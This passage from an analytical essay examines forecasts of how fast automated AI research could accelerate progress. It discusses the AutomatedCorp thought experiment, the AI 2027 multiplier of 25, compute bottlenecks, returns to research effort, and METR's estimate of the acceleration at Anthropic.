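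Later work suggests this effect is large. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. Switching to the transformer was equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute in very small training runs and about 91 times as much at the scale of 2017. The paper estimated that algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have become only 155 times more efficient if runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. In that case, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7.

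NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp have the same fixed stock of chips, so slower progress at constant compute holds both back and needn't change the ratio between their speeds. But if progress without growing compute goes at half the historical pace, a 20-fold speedup delivers about ten years of progress at the historical pace in one year, not 20. The figures describe only the first stage of training, and we know much less about how later stages depend on scale. Forethought points out that a company starting with far more compute might find many improvements that were invisible at earlier scales. Its progress could then be faster than the historical record suggests.

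*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing forecasts. Software and compute grew together in the past, so estimates of how much research effort contributes may include gains that were possible only with more compute. The paper also lists ways around a compute shortage, such as experiments that use less compute and algorithmic progress that needs no experiments.

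### How to find out

One possible test is the recent acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

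The estimate weakens one of Epoch AI's earlier arguments, that automating parts of research had so far brought only marginal benefits. But Anthropic's compute, unlike AutomatedCorp's, wasn't fixed. Tadepalli points out that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive, and calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

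Recent theory doesn't fill the gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it for future research. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now teach us more than further modelling. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers, which would directly show how scarce compute affects progress. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

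The second kind of test is itself limited by computing power, the constraint it is meant to study, because checking a method at full scale takes a full-scale training run. Few organisations can afford one, and those few already hold much of the relevant evidence. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the case for making AI companies' internal data on these questions public.

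## What does the estimate do in takeoff forecasts, and what has happened since?

A month before the thought experiment appeared, Kokotajlo and Lifland used a similar number in their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*. Takeoff is the period between AI that can automate AI research and AI far beyond human ability. They expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to speed up algorithmic progress 25-fold. Such a system matches the best human researcher but works 30 times faster, and is cheap enough for a company to run 30 copies for every human researcher it employs. AutomatedCorp has a 50-fold advantage in both speed and number, so Greenblatt's guess of 20 is more cautious.

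Kokotajlo and Lifland split takeoff into stages and guessed how long each would take human researchers with no help from AI and no extra compute. A simulation then shortens those times according to the progress multiplier, which rises during each stage.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone | Forecast time to next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 0.3 years |
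| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

How long the 19 years of human-only work in the second row would take with automation depends heavily on the multiplier. At a constant multiplier of 5, the work would take nearly four years, and at a constant 25, about nine months. The simulation gives less than four months because the multiplier is already climbing towards 250. The human-only times are also very uncertain, and the 80% range for the 19-year figure runs from 2.3 to 380 years.

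### Where the 25 came from

One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's methods starts with today's staff and changes one thing at a time. First, everyone works 30 times faster while the chips stay the same, so each researcher has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work. To estimate the effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of normal speed. They lowered this to 40%, since research at frontier companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speedup of about 7 times.

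This step matters most for the compute dispute, but very little evidence supports it. If they had kept the 60%, a similar extrapolation would have given about 14. The extrapolation also assumes that each further cut in compute reduces progress by roughly the same proportion. The CES model behaves this way when rho is 0, so the method assumes from the start that there is no hard cap.

Next they added 30 times as many researchers, which they thought would triple progress. The extra staff could watch experiments and stop them early, design each one more carefully, and pursue work that needs little compute, such as theory.

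They then estimated the gain from making everyone as good as the company's best. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked friends who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if all their colleagues matched the best one rather than the median one. The median of eight answers was 6.25 times; Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected 4. They counted only half of this gain on a multiplicative scale (the square root, 2.5) because real companies already employ some of their best people.

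Finally, they made a deduction because copies of one AI system would share blind spots. They called its size a wild guess, and it roughly halves the total:

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

The 90% range is 8 to 139.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used an earlier survey, from March 2024, of five current or former employees of frontier AI companies. The respondents imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the effect on overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this mean, because about half of current progress comes from training compute rather than algorithms, and multiplied it by 2.5 for the better staff, which gave 24.

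They were surprised by how well the two results agreed, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. Both results include the same factor of 2.5, and only the first includes a deduction for lack of diversity. The survey question described copies of a whole, varied human workforce, so the survey result doesn't reflect any lack of diversity. Applying the same deduction would lower it from 24 to about 12.

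A third calculation multiplied separate guesses for gains such as better choice of experiments, smaller experiments and fewer bugs, and gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside because it "feels too high". The five surveyed employees' answers about individual gains multiplied to about 14 on average, nearly three times their direct answer. People who estimate gains one by one may count some of them twice. This could also affect the calculation that reached 26, which multiplied separate guesses too.

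Surveys of this kind have not gained much credibility since. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. The same criticisms apply to polls of five, six and eight people.

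The forecast of 25 doesn't depend on the thought experiment, which came later, and it draws on a different intuition. Asking researchers what they would do with less compute is closer to their experience than asking about a company that works for one week a year. But Lifland worked on both, and both rest on similar assumptions about the automated workforce. The figure of 25 gives some support to Greenblatt's 20, but it is another judgement from the same small group of forecasters.

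### Whether the burst would last

A multiplier describes the pace of progress at one moment, but a takeoff also depends on how long that pace lasts. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt argues that with a multiplier above 20, it would be hard for a company not to make at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within a year. Those three years are measured at the usual pace of progress from all sources, not just algorithms. He assumes the company reaches this point before 2032, pushes ahead as fast as it can and meets no outside obstacles.

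He thinks a jump of this size would matter a great deal, because if it takes four years to get from the systems of early 2025 to full automation, another four years' worth of progress should also be a very large step. He also expects growth in compute to slow by around 2030, which would slow algorithmic progress too. A 20-fold speedup at that point would multiply a slower pace of progress.

If a 20-fold speedup lasted all year, and algorithms normally supplied half of all progress, the company would make more than ten years' worth of progress in that year. Greenblatt's figure of three years therefore allows for the speedup to fade considerably. Others think it would fade even faster. Each improvement makes the AI researchers better or cheaper, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one may be harder to find.

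The balance between these effects is called the returns to research effort, or r. Alan Chan and colleagues, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, explain it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They write A for the quality of AI software and assume that, after full automation, the research workforce grows in proportion to A. Then:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

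Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. Progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1, holds a steady pace if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. Using averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

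That calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the initial jump that the thought experiment is about. The jump matters most if r is below 1. If r is about 0.74, for example, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. By a new calculation with the same formula, a company that starts 20 times faster than today would still make about five years' worth of algorithmic progress in its first year. That would come to three years' worth of overall progress if compute kept growing as usual and algorithms supplied half of normal progress. A company that starts only 5 times faster would make less than two years' worth of overall progress. Greenblatt's claim can therefore hold even with quite steep diminishing returns, but only if the initial speedup is something like his 20.

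The estimates of r measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can have depends on the cost of running them. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research labour from the number of people publishing papers in a field. Some omissions could instead make the estimates too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and treating a more capable system as merely more researchers may undervalue it. Whatever r is now, it must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

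The paper also contains a short version of the slow-company argument. Chan and colleagues argue that the speedups could be substantial because, in the reverse case, AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked a tenth as fast. They give no figure for the slowdown or the implied speedup. The many prominent names on the paper suggest that senior researchers find the intuition reasonable, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Davidson is a co-author and Greenblatt gave feedback.

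Their estimate of workforce size is more useful. They calculate that if systems as good as expert researchers cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. AutomatedCorp's workforce, equivalent to 10 million, falls within that range.

### Slower forecasts, then faster ones

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the method behind the figure of 25. The older forecast treated labour as the only input to software progress. The new model adds compute for experiments, lets a company's compute grow during takeoff, and separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding help less and less because experiments become the bottleneck. A fast takeoff then depends mainly on AI systems that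 get more out of each experiment.

This made a rapid takeoff less likely. In the older forecast, each doubling of the speedup took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, with better research taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 20% more time than the one before. The doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. The forecasters estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI has moved through the human range at other skills, so the evidence for this part of the model is indirect.

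*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), which links to the thought experiment, instead starts from trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a fixed level of performance, adjusts for gains in capability, and converts everything into an equivalent number of parallel workers. Its model phases in the boost from automation and uses r to work out what follows. The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural unit because it thinks better judgement, not more workers, would drive most of an explosion. The slow companies differ in the number of workers, their judgement and their speed all at once, so a single multiplier for AutomatedCorp can't settle which model is better.

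In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in August 2026 but apparently recorded early that year, Lifland gave his own median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence as two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. The median in the 2025 forecast was about one year.

Meanwhile, forecasts of when automation would begin moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and added coding speedups and company revenue as evidence. AI progress was still behind the *AI 2027* scenario then, with a preliminary count in July putting it at roughly 75% of the predicted pace.

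METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Keeping only the model's simulations that match the 1.7 gives a median of February 2027, though adding an estimate of 1.2 for May makes the prediction later. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

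However, the milestone's definition has changed since the 2025 forecast. It is now roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A company could reach that point with far fewer AI researchers, and slower ones, than AutomatedCorp has. The new date is therefore a forecast of when full automation becomes worthwhile, not of when progress will be 20 or 25 times faster.

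### What today's speedups can tell us

The figure for Anthropic is uncertain. According to Lorica, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent harder research. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be below about 1.4 times rather than 1.7.

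Even so, Lifland and colleagues point out that a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times more productive. If algorithms normally supply half of progress and AI has sped up only that half, algorithmic progress must be about 2.4 times as fast. Labour must have grown by a larger factor, unless compute for experiments grew to match.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) finds that coding agents have had an uneven effect on the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed three quarters of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

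OpenAI's earlier figures, described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, show how hard it is to convert such numbers into a progress multiplier. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026 as use of coding agents grew. But available compute had also grown substantially, so the agents' share of the increase is unclear. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did little of the high-level planning.

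AutomatedCorp never has to wait for people, but at a partly automated company the remaining human work can hold everything else back. Readers of a post about Anthropic by METR's Thomas Kwa discussed the simplest case, in which researchers spend half their time on things other than coding and neither kind of work can replace the other. Even instant coding could then at most double their output. Kokotajlo and Lifland built a similar limit into their 2025 forecast, where a superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100-fold but algorithmic progress only 5-fold, because people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Small gains today could therefore be followed by a much larger jump once AI takes over the last human tasks.

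They are equally compatible with a low ceiling on the speedup. In the CES model with equal weights, making algorithmic progress 2.4 times faster takes about 6 times as much labour if rho is 0 and about 9 times as much if rho is -0.4. Companies' measurements of what their agents contribute are too rough to distinguish these two increases in labour. Yet the speedup has no limit if rho is 0 and always stays below 6 times if rho is -0.4.
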